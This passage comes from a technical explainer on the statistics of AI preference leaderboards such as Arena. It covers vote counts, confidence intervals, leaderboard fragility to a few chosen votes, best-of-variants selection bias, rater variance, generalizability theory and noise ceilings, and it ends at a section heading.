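Contests at the top of a current leaderboard are much closer than Lee's median contest, at 82%. On 22 November 2026, Arena's text leaderboard drew on 9,241,799 votes for 427 models. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led with 1,527 points, Gemini 4 Argon had 1,520, and the model in fifteenth place had 1,493. The 34-point gap between first and fifteenth corresponds to a win rate of 55%, so every contest among the top fifteen falls within Lee's "close" range, most of them far inside it.

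A 7-point lead implies a win rate of about 51%. By the formula, separating the top two models would take about 26,000 decisive votes in direct match-ups between them. This estimate is a little high because Arena's scores count ties as half a win. About 23% of the leader's votes appear to be ties, judging by Arena's figures without ties. At that rate, a 51% win rate means winning 51.3% of decisive votes, so about 20,000 votes would be enough, about 15,000 of them decisive.

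Small changes in the scores also greatly change the number of votes needed. Four days earlier, Arena scored the same two models 5 points apart, a gap that would take about 51,000 decisive votes to detect. For software prompts on 22 November, Arena scored them 1 point apart, and separating them would take more than 1.2 million decisive votes.

No pair of models gets close to that many. The 427 models form 90,951 pairs, so the average pair has about 100 votes, which is enough to reliably detect only a win rate of 66% or more. Arena's joint Bradley–Terry fit gets around this by using indirect evidence. If A and B have both played C, their results against C help predict how A would do against B, and the fit combines such evidence over every opponent that links them.

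Comparing two models indirectly takes more votes. A direct comparison of models A and B over n near-even votes estimates the difference between their Bradley–Terry scores with a variance of about 4/n. If A and B instead each receive n votes against other models, each score contributes 4/n and the difference has a variance of 8/n. To match the direct comparison's precision, each model then needs twice as many votes, or four times as many in total. However, these votes also help estimate the other models' scores.

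A vote carries less information when one model is much weaker than the other. The information is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the expected win rate. Compared with a vote between evenly matched models, a vote carries 92% as much information when the models are 100 Elo points apart, and 33% as much when they are 400 points apart.

The joint fit relies on assumptions to gain this efficiency. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) points out that it assumes preferences are transitive, meaning that if A beats B and B beats C, A will beat C. It also requires a chain of match-ups linking every pair of models. Singh and colleagues found that Arena had cut the sampling of 205 out of 243 public models to nearly zero, often without notice. A model that is no longer sampled keeps its old results, and its position relative to newer models then depends on the few opponents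 that were compared with both.

### Confidence intervals and rank spread

Arena publishes a 95% confidence interval around each score, which LMArena now calculates with a formula instead of by repeatedly resampling the votes. For a model that plays n near-even votes, the variance above implies an interval of about ±681/√n Elo points. Arena's table with intervals, which has nearly the same scores as the November leaderboards, agrees well with this:

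| Position | Score | Votes | Published interval | 681/√n | Rank spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,526 | 4,273 | ±10 | ±10.4 | 1–3 |
| 2 | 1,522 | 20,779 | ±5 | ±4.7 | 1–3 |
| 3 | 1,511 | 12,696 | ±6 | ±6.0 | 1–8 |
| 4 | 1,507 | 15,793 | ±6 | ±5.4 | 3–10 |
| 6 | 1,503 | 84,375 | ±3 | ±2.3 | 3–11 |
| 24 | 1,485 | 3,995 | ±10 | ±10.8 | 9–50 |

In a narrower Arena ranking, the leader had 605 votes and an interval of ±25. Cutting that interval to ±10 takes about seven times as many votes.

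If the errors in the top two scores are roughly independent, the leader's 4-point advantage has an interval of about ±11 points, so the leader could be anywhere from 15 points better than the runner-up to 7 points worse.

The rank spread in the last column uses these intervals to give each model's best and worst possible ranks. Arena defines the best possible rank as one plus the number of models whose intervals lie entirely above the model's own. The worst possible rank is one plus the number of other models whose upper ends are higher than the model's lower end. The leader's interval runs from 1,516 to 1,536. No other interval lies entirely above that, so the leader's best rank is 1. The second and third models have upper ends of 1,527 and 1,517, both above 1,516, so the leader's worst rank is 3. The model in twenty-fourth place could rank anywhere from 9th to 50th, mostly because it has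 only about 4,000 votes.

Arena treats two models as tied if their rank spreads overlap, which produces too many ties. The first model (1–3) and the fourth (3–10) count as tied because both spreads include rank 3, yet their confidence intervals, 1,516–1,536 and 1,501–1,513, don't overlap. The gap of 19 points is about 3.2 times the standard error of the difference, which is clearly significant by an ordinary test. Two models can differ significantly even when their confidence intervals overlap. If both have the same standard error, their intervals overlap until the gap reaches 3.9 times that error, but a test of the difference needs a gap of only 2.8 times.

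A reader who scans a leaderboard for gaps makes many comparisons at once. Fifteen models form 105 pairs, and if all fifteen were equally good, about five pairs would still show a significant difference at the 5% level. The standard Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance level by the number of tests, holds the chance of any false alarm to 5% but requires about 2.2 times as many votes per pair. Similarly, if each of the 427 intervals has a 95% chance of containing the true score, about 21 will miss it.

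### How few votes can decide first place

When two models are nearly tied, a few votes can decide which one ranks higher. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (Huang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) searches for the smallest set of votes whose removal would change the leader. Trying every set would take far too long, so the method estimates how much each vote contributes to the gap between two models, removes the most influential votes, and refits the scores without them. The refit confirms every reversal the method reports, though a smaller set of votes might also have changed the leader.

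Deleting just two of 57,477 Arena votes changed the top-ranked model from one version of GPT-4 to another, GPT-4-1106-preview. Both deleted votes were losses by GPT-4-1106-preview to much weaker models, then ranked 43rd and 45th.

Upsets like these affect a score more than other votes do because each vote moves the score in proportion to the difference between the result and the prediction. A loss that a model had a 95% chance of avoiding moves its score nearly twice as much as a loss in an even contest. Even so, for a model with 4,000 near-even votes, deleting one such loss raises the score by only about 0.17 Elo points, while its confidence interval is about ±11. Two votes can change the leader only if the top two models have almost exactly the same score, and the confidence intervals already show when they are that close.

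Huang and colleagues found other leaderboards less fragile:

| Data | Votes or games to delete | Total | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena, human votes | 2 | 57,477 | 0.003% |
| NBA basketball | 17 | 109,892 | 0.02% |
| Chatbot Arena, judge model | 9 | 49,938 | 0.02% |
| WebDev Arena | 18 | 10,501 | 0.17% |
| MT-Bench, judge model | 40 | 2,400 | 1.7% |
| MT-Bench, human votes | 92 | 3,355 | 2.7% |

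They suggest that MT-Bench is sturdier because of its expert annotators and carefully chosen questions. Experts can't be the whole explanation, since MT-Bench was also fairly sturdy when a language model did the judging. MT-Bench compares only six models, and Huang and colleagues found that sensitivity depends on the gap between scores. The basketball result shows that a ranking can be fragile even without careless voters or vague prompts.

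A lead can be statistically secure even if deleting a small percentage of the votes would erase it. Suppose A beats B in 510,000 of a million votes. That lead is 20 standard errors, yet deleting 20,000 of A's wins, or 2% of the votes, would leave a tie. Such a deletion deliberately takes votes from only one side, which almost never happens by chance. Huang and colleagues' stronger finding is that some leaderboards lost their sole leader after a small deletion, even though confidence intervals had separated that leader from the other models.

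Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi (2026), in *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation*, extended the search to adding and reversing votes. On the same 57,477 Arena votes, they changed the leader by deleting five votes, reversing three or adding nine. Huang and colleagues needed only two deletions. On WebDev Arena, the two studies report 18 and 179. The counts evidently depend heavily on the search and how it fits the scores.

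Oyarhoseini and colleagues also set a harder target, in which the challenger had to lead by enough that the two confidence intervals no longer overlapped. This took about 13 times as many changes on average. When they instead changed up to 30 votes at random, the overall ranking barely moved. Close ranks are thus much more vulnerable to deliberately chosen changes than to the same amount of ordinary noise. Huang and colleagues cite earlier work in which a few hundred planted votes among 1.7 million significantly changed Arena's top ranks.

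### Publishing the best of several variants

Chance can also favour one side even when no one tampers with the votes. Singh and colleagues found that some companies tested many unreleased variants on Arena and published a score only for the one they chose to release. Meta tested 27 before releasing its Llama 4 models in early 2025. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, whose models also compete on Arena.

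Suppose a company submits N equally good variants and publishes the highest score. Each score is the true value plus a random error, and the highest score tends to have a positive error. If the errors are independent and normal, the highest score is too high by an average of 0.56 standard errors when N is 2, 1.54 when N is 10 and 2.25 when N is 50. With 3,000 near-even votes per variant, the standard error is about 6.3 Elo points, so these average excesses are about 4, 10 and 14 points.

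Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of Cohere's Aya-Vision-8B to Arena. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of the larger Aya-Vision-32B scored 1,059 and 1,097, and nine models ranked between them. In the team's simulation, testing more variants raised the best score by 50 to 100 points.

Arena replied that the confidence intervals of the identical copies overlap, so their scores are consistent with ordinary noise. This is correct, since the 17-point difference is only about 1.1 standard errors. But ordinary noise is enough to cause the selection effect, because a company that publishes the higher of two noisy scores raises its published score on average.

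Arena's objection to the simulation is stronger. The size of the simulated boost depends on how much the variants differ, and Singh and colleagues chose that spread arbitrarily. If a company chooses a variant because voters really do prefer it, the variant's higher score is not inflated. Arena estimated that luck alone would add about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, close to the 14 points from the simple calculation. Arena called such boosts minimal, though 11 points separate third place from tenth on the November 2026 leaderboard.

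The two sides also disagree about fairness. Singh and colleagues describe private testing as an undisclosed privilege of a few companies. Arena says that it published its policy in March 2024, that any developer may submit variants as capacity allows, and that it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere in 2025. In its first response, Arena stressed that it publishes only the score of the model a company releases. The programmer and blogger Simon Willison objected that this didn't address the central complaint, that companies can pick their highest scorer and keep the other results private. According to Arena's *FAQ*, companies still test variants under codenames, and a variant's score becomes public if the company releases the variant and it meets Arena's requirements.

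New votes gradually reduce the bias because they are cast after the selection and aren't affected by the luck that influenced it. If a company has tested more than ten variants in parallel, Arena promised to label the score "provisional" until it has 2,000 fresh votes. If the test votes stay in the average, an 11-point boost from 3,000 of them will still be about 6.6 points when the label is removed, and about 2.5 points after 10,000 fresh votes. Discarding the test votes would remove the boost immediately.

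## When raters differ consistently, more prompts do not help

The vote counts in the previous section assume that votes are independent. That is roughly true when each vote comes from a different person, but in a paid study, a few dozen raters usually judge many items each. A rater's random errors still average out over those items, but a preference for long answers affects every vote that rater casts.

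### The variance of a win rate

Suppose each rater has a personal win rate for model A, the share of comparisons that A would win if this person judged an endless supply of prompts. Let σ_r be the standard deviation of personal win rates across the rater pool. Items differ as well, so let σ_i be the standard deviation across items of the share of the pool that prefers A. The remainder, with variance σ_e², contains momentary slips and one rater's reaction to one particular item. If n_r raters all judge the same n_i items, the variance of the measured win rate is

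Var(win rate) = σ_r²/n_r + σ_i²/n_i + σ_e²/(n_r × n_i)

More prompts shrink the second and third terms but leave the first unchanged.

If raters' personal win rates vary with a standard deviation of 10 points, the first term alone gives a study with 25 raters a standard error of 10/√25 = 2 points. A test at the 5% level with 90% power needs a margin of 3.24 standard errors, so the study can't reliably detect a margin smaller than about 6.5 points, however many prompts it uses.

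The table below assumes that every vote is on a new prompt, which makes the second and third terms as small as the number of votes allows. When preferences are nearly even, a single vote has a variance of about 0.25, of which 0.01 comes from differences between raters.

| Raters | Votes per rater | Total votes | Standard error (points) | Smallest reliably detectable margin (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
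| 25 | 40 | 1,000 | 2.5 | 8.2 |
| 25 | 400 | 10,000 | 2.1 | 6.7 |
| 25 | 4,000 | 100,000 | 2.0 | 6.5 |
| 250 | 4 | 1,000 | 1.7 | 5.4 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 | 1.6 | 5.1 |

A thousand votes from a thousand people can detect a smaller margin than 100,000 votes from 25 people. The formula for independent votes gives a detectable margin of 0.5 points for those 100,000 votes, which is far too small. With the same spread of tastes, detecting a 51% win rate takes at least 1,050 raters. Cohere's 65 annotators could detect a margin of about 4 points at best, ten times Command A's 0.4-point lead over GPT-4o (a 50.4% win rate).

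The 10-point spread is an assumption, but a study can estimate its own spread if it records who cast each vote. If each rater cast 40 votes, observed win rates would vary by about 8 points by chance, even among raters with identical tastes. A true spread of 10 points would appear as 12.6. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Reliability*, a textbook chapter on measuring AI systems, describes the same inflation in estimates of how much models differ, and corrects it by subtracting the average squared standard error from the observed variance.

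The standard error of the overall win rate needs no such correction. If every rater judges different prompts, an analyst can treat the 25 observed win rates as the sample and divide their standard deviation by √25. This gives 12.6/5 = 2.5 points, as in the first row of the table.

The rater term matters only if the study is meant to describe people beyond those who took part. If a company wants to know what its own 25 editors prefer, and all 25 took part, it can drop σ_r²/n_r and get a more precise estimate by adding prompts. Most published win rates are meant to apply more widely, so they need to include the term.

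### Generalizability theory

Educational researchers faced the same problem with exams, where a student's mark depends partly on which questions come up and who grades the answers. Lee Cronbach and colleagues developed generalizability theory to address it in a 1972 book, and Robert Brennan's 2001 textbook is now a standard reference. Researchers using the method first estimate how much each source contributes to the variation in scores. They then predict how reliable scores would be with different numbers of questions and graders, which is called a decision study.

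For models in place of students, the generalizability coefficient is

G = σ_s² / (σ_s² + σ_sr²/n_r + σ_si²/n_i + σ_sir²/(n_r × n_i))

Here σ_s² is the variance of the models' true average scores, σ_sr² measures how much raters disagree about which models are better, σ_si² measures how much the differences between models change from item to item, and σ_sir² is the remaining variance. G is the share of the variation in average scores that reflects real differences between models. Researchers often aim for a G of at least 0.8.

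A rater's general leniency does not appear in the formula, because giving every model an extra point leaves the ranking the same. Leniency also cancels in a pairwise vote, because the same person judges both answers.

As the number of items grows, G approaches σ_s² / (σ_s² + σ_sr²/n_r). *Ask Which, Not How Good* (Anand, 2026) derives this ceiling for benchmarks scored by a single judge and notes that only more judges can raise it.

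G also depends on how much the models differ. *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory* (2025) reports a coefficient of 0.81 with only two human raters and two writing tasks. Students differ widely in how well they write, while the leading language models are often close in quality. Replacing a varied set of models with ten nearly equal ones lowers G, even if every score is as precise as before.

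For this reason, the standard error is usually the better guide to what a win rate can detect. It is also easier to estimate. In Anand's data, the smallest detectable difference was uncertain by about ±7%, while σ_s² was uncertain by more than 100%.

### Eight models, three raters and 290 sentences

Sadab and Sakhawat (2026), in *Two Emojis of Difference*, applied this theory to their own benchmark and found that the data did not support their original ranking. Eight language models had each summarized the emotion of Bangla sentences in one to five emojis. Three fluent Bangla speakers then rated all eight responses to each of 290 sentences on a scale from 1 to 5, giving a complete set of 6,960 ratings. The models' average ratings ranged from 3.33 for Grok-4-Fast to 3.67 for Gemma-3-27B.

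The usual analysis averages the three ratings of each response and tests whether two models differ consistently across sentences. This test showed significant differences in 19 of the 28 pairs of models, or 13 after correcting for multiple testing. When Sadab and Sakhawat instead treated the three raters as a sample from a larger population, none of the 28 differences was significant.

Both analyses use the same ratings but measure the models' differences against different kinds of error. The differences were 18.6 times what the leftover scatter between sentences would produce on average, but only 0.59 times what the raters' disagreement about the models would produce. All three raters favoured the same model in only five of the 28 pairs, compared with about seven if they had chosen at random.

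Removing one rater changed the winner in two of three cases. Claude 3 Haiku came third with all three raters, first without one of them and last without another.

With only three raters, a difference must exceed 4.3 standard errors to be significant. The second analysis could therefore have missed a sizeable difference between the models, so it does not show that they are equally good.

The study had a generalizability coefficient of 0.336. Sadab and Sakhawat calculate that with the same 290 sentences, reaching 0.8 would take 27 raters and reaching 0.9 would take 70. By their figures, with three raters, even an unlimited number of sentences would raise the coefficient only to about 0.35.

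The estimate of 27 raters is probably too low. It appears to treat all the observed spread in the eight average ratings as real, although rater disagreement alone produces some spread. The standard estimate of σ_s² subtracts that part, and here the result is negative. The data therefore can't show that 27 raters, or any other number, would be enough.

Part of the disagreement comes from emoji use. Models that used more emojis got higher ratings, and the average number of emojis accounted for 78.7% of the variance between the models' average ratings. Each extra emoji added about 0.16 points, so two nearly cover the gap between first and last place. But the effect differed sharply between raters. An extra emoji added 0.33 points for one rater and 0.09 for another, and had no clear effect for the third. The ranking therefore depended heavily on how many people on the panel shared the first rater's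 taste.

Sadab and Sakhawat also ranked the models using only the 2,599 comparisons in which both models had used the same number of emojis. Gemini 2.0 Flash rose from sixth place to first, with a win rate of 60%, and Grok-4-Fast rose from last to fourth. The new order was almost unrelated to the old one (a correlation of 0.12), though they describe it as a reversal. The new ranking also comes from the same three raters, and its confidence intervals treat the comparisons as independent, so Gemini's first place is no better supported than Gemma's was.

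The raters were university-educated and of similar age, and they rated emojis on a five-point scale instead of choosing between two chatbot answers, so the figure of 27 raters doesn't transfer to preference win rates. The choice of test still matters for win rates, because an analysis that ignores who cast each vote can find significant differences that a new panel would not reproduce.

### More items or more raters per item

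The number of people in a study is separate from the number who judge each item. A study could use 25 raters and still collect only one vote per item. If n_r raters share V votes equally and each item receives K votes, the variance of the win rate is

Var(win rate) = σ_r²/n_r + K × σ_i²/V + σ_e²/V

For a fixed number of raters and votes, the variance is smallest when each prompt gets one vote (K = 1). Suppose the share of people who prefer A varies between prompts with a standard deviation of 20 points, and 25 raters like those in the earlier example cast 1,000 votes. The standard error is 2.5 points if each vote is on a different prompt and 4.0 points if all 25 people judge the same 40 prompts.

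Research on translation supports the same advice. Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability*, had professional translators mark errors in machine translations of 181 documents. Seven translators worked on English to German and six on English to Chinese. For each document, three of them rated every translation. The researchers then simulated many smaller studies by sampling from the nearly 140,000 ratings, and checked how often one study confirmed another.

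Their measure, stable ranking probability, is the chance that a second study puts every pair of systems in the same order as the first, counting only pairs that differed significantly in the first. For the same number of ratings, rankings were consistently more stable when each document was rated once than when half as many documents were rated twice. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) cites a similar result by Dorner and Hardt for binary comparisons, which holds for large budgets under certain assumptions.

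Rankings were also more stable when the same person rated every system's translation of a document. For English to German, this roughly doubled the stable ranking probability compared with assigning translations freely. A side-by-side vote has the same advantage because one rater judges both models. But if one rater compares A with C and another compares B with C, the measured difference between A and B includes the difference between the two raters.

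Riley and colleagues drew all their simulated studies from the same few translators, so the results show how stable a ranking is within that group. A new group could produce a different ranking.

### *Forest vs Tree* and its follow-up

Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2025), in *Forest vs Tree*, reached a different conclusion for tests that compare a model's labels with human labels. They used four collections of human judgments:

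| Data | Items | Raters |
|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | 107,620 social media comments | 17,280 |
| DICES | 350 chatbot conversations, rated for safety | 123 |
| D3code | 4,554 texts, rated for offensiveness | 4,309, from 21 countries |
| Jobs | 2,000 tweets about work | 5 per tweet |

None of these is large enough to try every study design, so the researchers built a simulator and fitted it to the data. For each item, it draws a probability for every label, such as 70% "toxic" and 30% "not toxic". The simulated humans and model A draw labels from these probabilities. Model B draws from the same probabilities mixed with random noise, so A is always the better match to the humans. The simulator repeats this 1,000 times to test whether a study of a given size would detect A's advantage.

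The researchers varied the total number of labels from 100 to 50,000 and the labels per item from 1 to 500. The table gives the smallest total that produced a significant result when noise made up 30% of B's probabilities, with the best number of labels per item in brackets.

| What the study measures | Toxicity | DICES | D3code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy: how often the model's most common label matches the humans' | 2,500 (1) | 1,000 (1) | 2,500 (2) |
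| Total variation: how far the model's mix of labels is from the humans' | 1,000 (120) | 500 (80) | 1,000 (140) |
| Wins: how often A's mix is closer to the humans' than B's | 2,500 (1) | 1,000 (20) | 2,500 (60) |

Accuracy depends only on each item's most common label, so extra items help more than extra labels per item. Extra labels per item can even hide the difference between the models, because each simulated model also answers K times, and taking its majority answer filters out B's noise. Total variation compares whole distributions, and a few labels per item aren't enough to tell a 60–40 split from an 80–20 split.

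Korn and Welty (2026) conclude in *Building better AI benchmarks*, a summary for Google Research, that the usual one to five raters per item are often too few and that reliable results often need more than ten. This applies when a study tries to capture the range of human opinion, but their accuracy results favour one or two raters per item.

Even for total variation, the best number of labels per item depends on the criterion. On these three data sets, 80 to 140 labels per item gave the lowest p-values, while five to seven gave the narrowest confidence intervals. The researchers also had no budget to test the simulator's advice in a real study.

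The simulator treats the labels on different items as independent, as if nobody judged more than one. In the follow-up, Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, dropped this assumption and resampled the real judgments in three ways:

- For DICES, where all 123 people rated every conversation, they drew whole raters and kept each person's answers across conversations.
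- For comparison, they drew answers separately for each item, which ignores what the same person said elsewhere.
- For Toxicity, where the same group of people labelled 20 comments at a time, they drew whole batches and then raters within each batch.

Accounting for which rater gave each label made the models harder to tell apart. On DICES, with 5,000 labels, the p-value for accuracy rose from 0.019 to 0.045. When the two models were more alike, 25,000 labels were enough to find a significant difference in accuracy if the analysis ignored who gave each label, but 50,000 were not enough if it took this into account. On Toxicity, keeping the batches together raised the number of labels needed to detect a difference in accuracy from 500 to 2,500. Because the researchers tested only a few label budgets, the true increase could be anywhere from about twofold to tenfold.

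Tracking individual raters also raised the best number of raters per item for some measures. For the average error in label proportions, the best number rose from 40 to 100 on DICES and from 9 to 20 on Toxicity. The exact numbers are uncertain because Toxicity has only about five real labels per comment, which the simulation had to reuse.

### From labels to pairwise preferences

A preference win rate has no human label for a model to match, because the human votes are the result. The "wins" measure in *Forest vs Tree* instead counts how often one model's labels are closer than the other's to the humans' labels. Homan, Korn and colleagues (2024) found in *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* that this measure gained more from extra items than from extra raters per item, because small changes in the two models' errors seldom change which error is smaller.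 Under the variance formula, extra items also help a preference win rate more than extra raters do, but the reason is different, since a new item adds information about other prompts as well as another vote.

The recommendation of ten or more raters per item therefore does not apply to a study that measures only the overall win rate. It becomes relevant when researchers want to know which items divide people, or whether a 50% win rate comes from two firmly opposed groups. The follow-up's main lesson applies to both kinds of study, because people who prefer one model's style bring that preference to every item they judge.

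How much raters differ may also depend on whether they score answers or choose between them. Anand found that judges disagreed much less about which models were better when they chose between two answers than when they gave scores from 0 to 5. The pairwise judges' win rates for a given model varied by only about 3 points, excluding any general leaning for or against the shared baseline model. If human raters varied that little, 25 of them could detect a margin of about 2 points instead of 6.5. But Anand's pairwise test used four judge models, and people may differ more.

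### A site with very many voters

Differences between raters add little to the sampling error of win rates on a site like Arena, where early voters averaged fewer than three votes each. With the 10-point spread from the earlier example, three votes per person on the same pair of models would raise the win rate's variance by about 8% compared with independent votes. The increase is smaller when a person's votes fall on different pairs.

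A few very active voters could change this. If ten people each cast 5% of the votes on a pair, their tastes alone would add a standard error of about 1.6 points, no matter how many other people voted. Knowing the number of registered users is therefore little help without also knowing how many votes each of them cast.

A perfectly even distribution would still not make the voters representative. Homan and colleagues caution that significance tests measure the error from drawing a limited sample and don't account for an unrepresentative one.

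Suppose programmers prefer model A 60% of the time and everyone else prefers it 45% of the time. If programmers cast 70% of the votes on a site, A's win rate is 55.5%. If 10% of the public are programmers, A's win rate among the public would be 46.5%, and A would lose. With a million votes, the site's 95% confidence interval would be about 0.1 points either way, but its win rate would still be 9 points above the public's.

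## Estimating a noise ceiling from repeated judgments

When several people judge the same items, researchers can estimate a noise ceiling, the best score that anything could reach against those judgments. The name covers three different quantities:

- the best possible accuracy at predicting single votes
- the largest win rate that the judgments allow
- the highest possible correlation with the raters' average judgment of each item

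Suppose 60% of raters prefer the first answer on half the items, and 40% prefer it on the other half. Nobody can predict single votes with more than 60% accuracy. A model's win rate on these items can't exceed 60% either, and it reaches 60% only if the model wrote the more popular answer every time. Adding raters doesn't change these two ceilings, but it raises the correlation ceiling toward 1. Predictions equal to the true shares would have a correlation of 0.54 with the averages of 10 raters per item, and 0.99 with the averages of 1,000.

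### From the agreement rate to the ceiling

Let pᵢ be the share of the rater pool that prefers the first answer on item i, and assume there are no ties. Two random raters agree if both choose the first answer or both choose the second, so the agreement rate is

a = mean of pᵢ² + (1 − pᵢ)²

The best guess about a single vote is the answer that most raters prefer. It is right with probability mᵢ = max(pᵢ, 1 − pᵢ), so the ceiling on accuracy is

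c = mean of max(pᵢ, 1 − pᵢ)

The agreement rate a is a lower bound on c. Agreement on one item is mᵢ² + (1 − mᵢ)². Since 1 − mᵢ ≤ mᵢ, this is at most mᵢ² + mᵢ(1 − mᵢ) = mᵢ. Averaging over items gives a ≤ c, so someone who always names the majority's choice agrees with individual raters at least as often as the raters agree with each other.

The upper limit comes from solving for mᵢ in terms of the item's own agreement aᵢ, which gives mᵢ = (1 + √(2aᵢ − 1))/2. The average of several square roots is never more than the square root of their average (a case of Jensen's inequality), so

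a ≤ c ≤ (1 + √(2a − 1))/2

| Agreement rate a | Lowest possible ceiling c | Highest possible ceiling c |
|---|---|---|
| 55% | 55% | 66% |
| 60% | 60% | 72% |
| 66% | 66% | 78% |
| 75% | 75% | 85% |
| 85% | 85% | 92% |

With 66% agreement, c is lowest if raters are unanimous on 32% of the items and evenly divided on the rest, and highest if they split 78 to 22 on every item.

The same ceiling applies to win rates. The share of raters who prefer model A on an item is either pᵢ or 1 − pᵢ, so it can't exceed mᵢ. A's win rate is the average of these shares, so it can't exceed c, and it equals c only when the majority favours A on every item. If agreement is 66% and A wins 55% of the votes, the majority must favour the other model on some items, because otherwise A would win at least 66%.

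### Agreement depends on the models

Raters whose ceiling is 78% for one pair of models could give a higher win rate to a model in another pair, because raters agree more when the gap in quality is larger. Suppose every item shows the same gap and the Bradley–Terry model holds. The ceiling then equals the share of raters who prefer the better answer. That share is 64% at a gap of 100 Elo points, where two raters agree 54% of the time, and 91% at 400 points, where they agree 83% of the time. A ceiling therefore applies only to a particular pair of models, prompt set and rater pool.

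Hwang, Naik and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation*, found this pattern among experts who judged long research reports written by AI systems. Five experts ranked reports from three systems at a time, with ties allowed, and two experts judged each comparison. The researchers then calculated agreement for different subsets of the six systems:

| Systems compared | Agreement between experts |
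|---|---|
| The two furthest apart in quality | 73.1% |
| Three of high, middle and low quality | 64.1% |
| The best three | 57.0% |
| The best two | 55.3% |
| All six | 55.0% |

If the study sampled all pairs equally, the figures for the two systems are based on only about 40 comparisons each. The 18-point difference between them would then have a standard error of about 10 points, so it is suggestive but not conclusive.

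These percentages can't go into the formula for c, because the experts could declare a tie. Hwang and colleagues count a comparison as a disagreement when one expert declares a tie and the other picks a winner. They say that giving half credit in such cases raises agreement from 55.0% to 82.9%. But only 45% of the comparisons were disagreements, so half credit could raise agreement to at most 77.5%. The 82.9% figure must come from another rule, such as giving these cases full credit or leaving them out.

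Published agreement rates are hard to compare because studies evaluate different systems and treat ties differently. The table below starts with three older reference points: InstructGPT, OpenAI's forerunner of ChatGPT; AlpacaFarm, a Stanford project that simulated human feedback; and MT-Bench. Hwang and colleagues collected the figures for OpenScholar, DeepResearch Bench and ResearchQA, which all evaluate research reports. The last row comes from *JEV versus LLMs* (Denney and DiGiuseppe, 2026), in which raters decided which of two survey answers showed more knowledge of interest rates.

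| Study | Agreement between people |
|---|---|
| InstructGPT (2022) | about 73% |
| AlpacaFarm (2023) | 66% |
| MT-Bench (2023) | 81% without ties, 63% with ties |
| OpenScholar (2024) | 68% |
| DeepResearch Bench (2025) | 68.4% |
| ResearchQA (2025) | 84% |
| Hwang and colleagues (2026) | 55.0% with ties |
| Denney and DiGiuseppe (2026) | 75.2%, no tie option |

Changing how ties are counted moves MT-Bench's agreement figure by 18 points, about as much as most of these studies differ from one another. The table therefore can't show whether agreement between people has risen or fallen over time.

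### Estimating the ceiling from a few votes

The formula for c uses the preferences of the whole rater pool, but a study has only a few votes per item. One way to estimate c is to remove one rater, predict that person's vote from the majority of the others, and repeat this for everyone. Another is to keep the rater's own vote in the majority. Here are both calculations for five invented items with five raters each:

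| Item | Votes for A and B | Pairs of raters who agree (of 10) | Votes predicted correctly by the other four raters | Votes that match the majority of all five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5–0 | 10 | 5 | 5 |
| 2 | 4–1 | 6 | 4 | 4 |
| 3 | 4–1 | 6 | 4 | 4 |
| 4 | 3–2 | 4 | 1.5 | 3 |
| 5 | 1–4 | 6 | 4 | 4 |
| All | 68% for A | 64% | 74% | 80% |

On item 4, removing one of the three A voters leaves a 2–2 split, so the prediction is a coin toss. Removing one of the two B voters leaves a 3–1 majority for A, so the prediction is wrong. The expected number of correct predictions is therefore 3 × ½ + 2 × 0 = 1.5.

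Leaving the rater out gives an estimate that is too low on average, because a small group's majority sometimes differs from the whole pool's. Including the rater gives one that is too high, because each vote counts toward the majority it is compared with. The agreement rate of 64% also limits c to between 64% and 76%. Five items are far too few to make any of these numbers reliable, but in a large study the true ceiling should lie between the two majority estimates.

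Researchers who study perception use these two estimates as lower and upper bounds. *Testing the limits of natural language models for predicting human language judgments* (2022) had groups of ten people choose between the same pairs of sentences. Its lower bound was how well the other nine predicted each person's choice. *Controversial Stimuli* (Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte, 2020) compared people's judgments of images with those of neural networks. Its lower bound was each person's correlation with the average of the others, and its upper bound was the highest average correlation that any single set of predictions could reach. *Perceived face similarity reflects inverse-generative and naturalistic discriminative objectives* (Guo, Schütt and colleagues, 2026) asked 864 people to rank pairs of faces by how different they looked, with twelve people per set. It averaged the rankings with and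 without the person being predicted.

The distance between the two bounds depends on the number of raters. If every item divides the pool 70 to 30, the true ceiling is 70%, and the average estimates are:

| Raters per item | Leaving the rater out | Including the rater |
|---|---|---|
| 2 or 3 | 58% | 79% |
| 5 | 61% | 75% |
| 10 | 66% | 71% |
| 30 | 69.5% | 70.1% |

With two or three raters, the leave-one-out estimate equals the agreement rate a, and the estimate that includes every rater equals (1 + a)/2. Two or three votes per item contain no information about the noise ceiling c beyond the agreement rate, however many items there are, because even with three raters the average chance of a unanimous vote is 1 − 3(1 − a)/2, which depends only on a.

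A fourth vote does add information. At 66% agreement, the two extreme cases are a mix of unanimous and evenly divided items, and a uniform set in which every item divides raters 78 to 22. Four raters would split 2–2 on about 26% of items in the mixed case and 17% in the uniform one. A study could use this difference to narrow the range of 66% to 78%, but it would need many items to measure the difference well.

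Fitting a beta-binomial model is a way to get a single estimate from few votes. The model assumes that the shares pᵢ follow a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. The analyst finds the curve that makes the observed vote counts most probable, then averages max(p, 1 − p) over it. If the order of the answers is random, the curve is symmetric and has a single parameter α, which the agreement rate determines:

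a = ½ + 1/(4α + 2)

When α is 1, every share from 0 to 1 is equally common, so agreement is 67% and the ceiling is 75%. An agreement rate of 66% gives a ceiling of about 74%.

This precision comes from assuming a beta distribution. A beta distribution can't have peaks at 0, ½ and 1 together, so it can't describe a mixture of unanimous and evenly divided items. If the items were such a mixture, the estimate of 74% would be 8 points too high, and two or three votes per item wouldn't be enough to detect the error. With four votes per item, an analyst can check the assumption by comparing the numbers of 2–2, 3–1 and 4–0 splits with the model's predictions.

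### Split halves and average ratings
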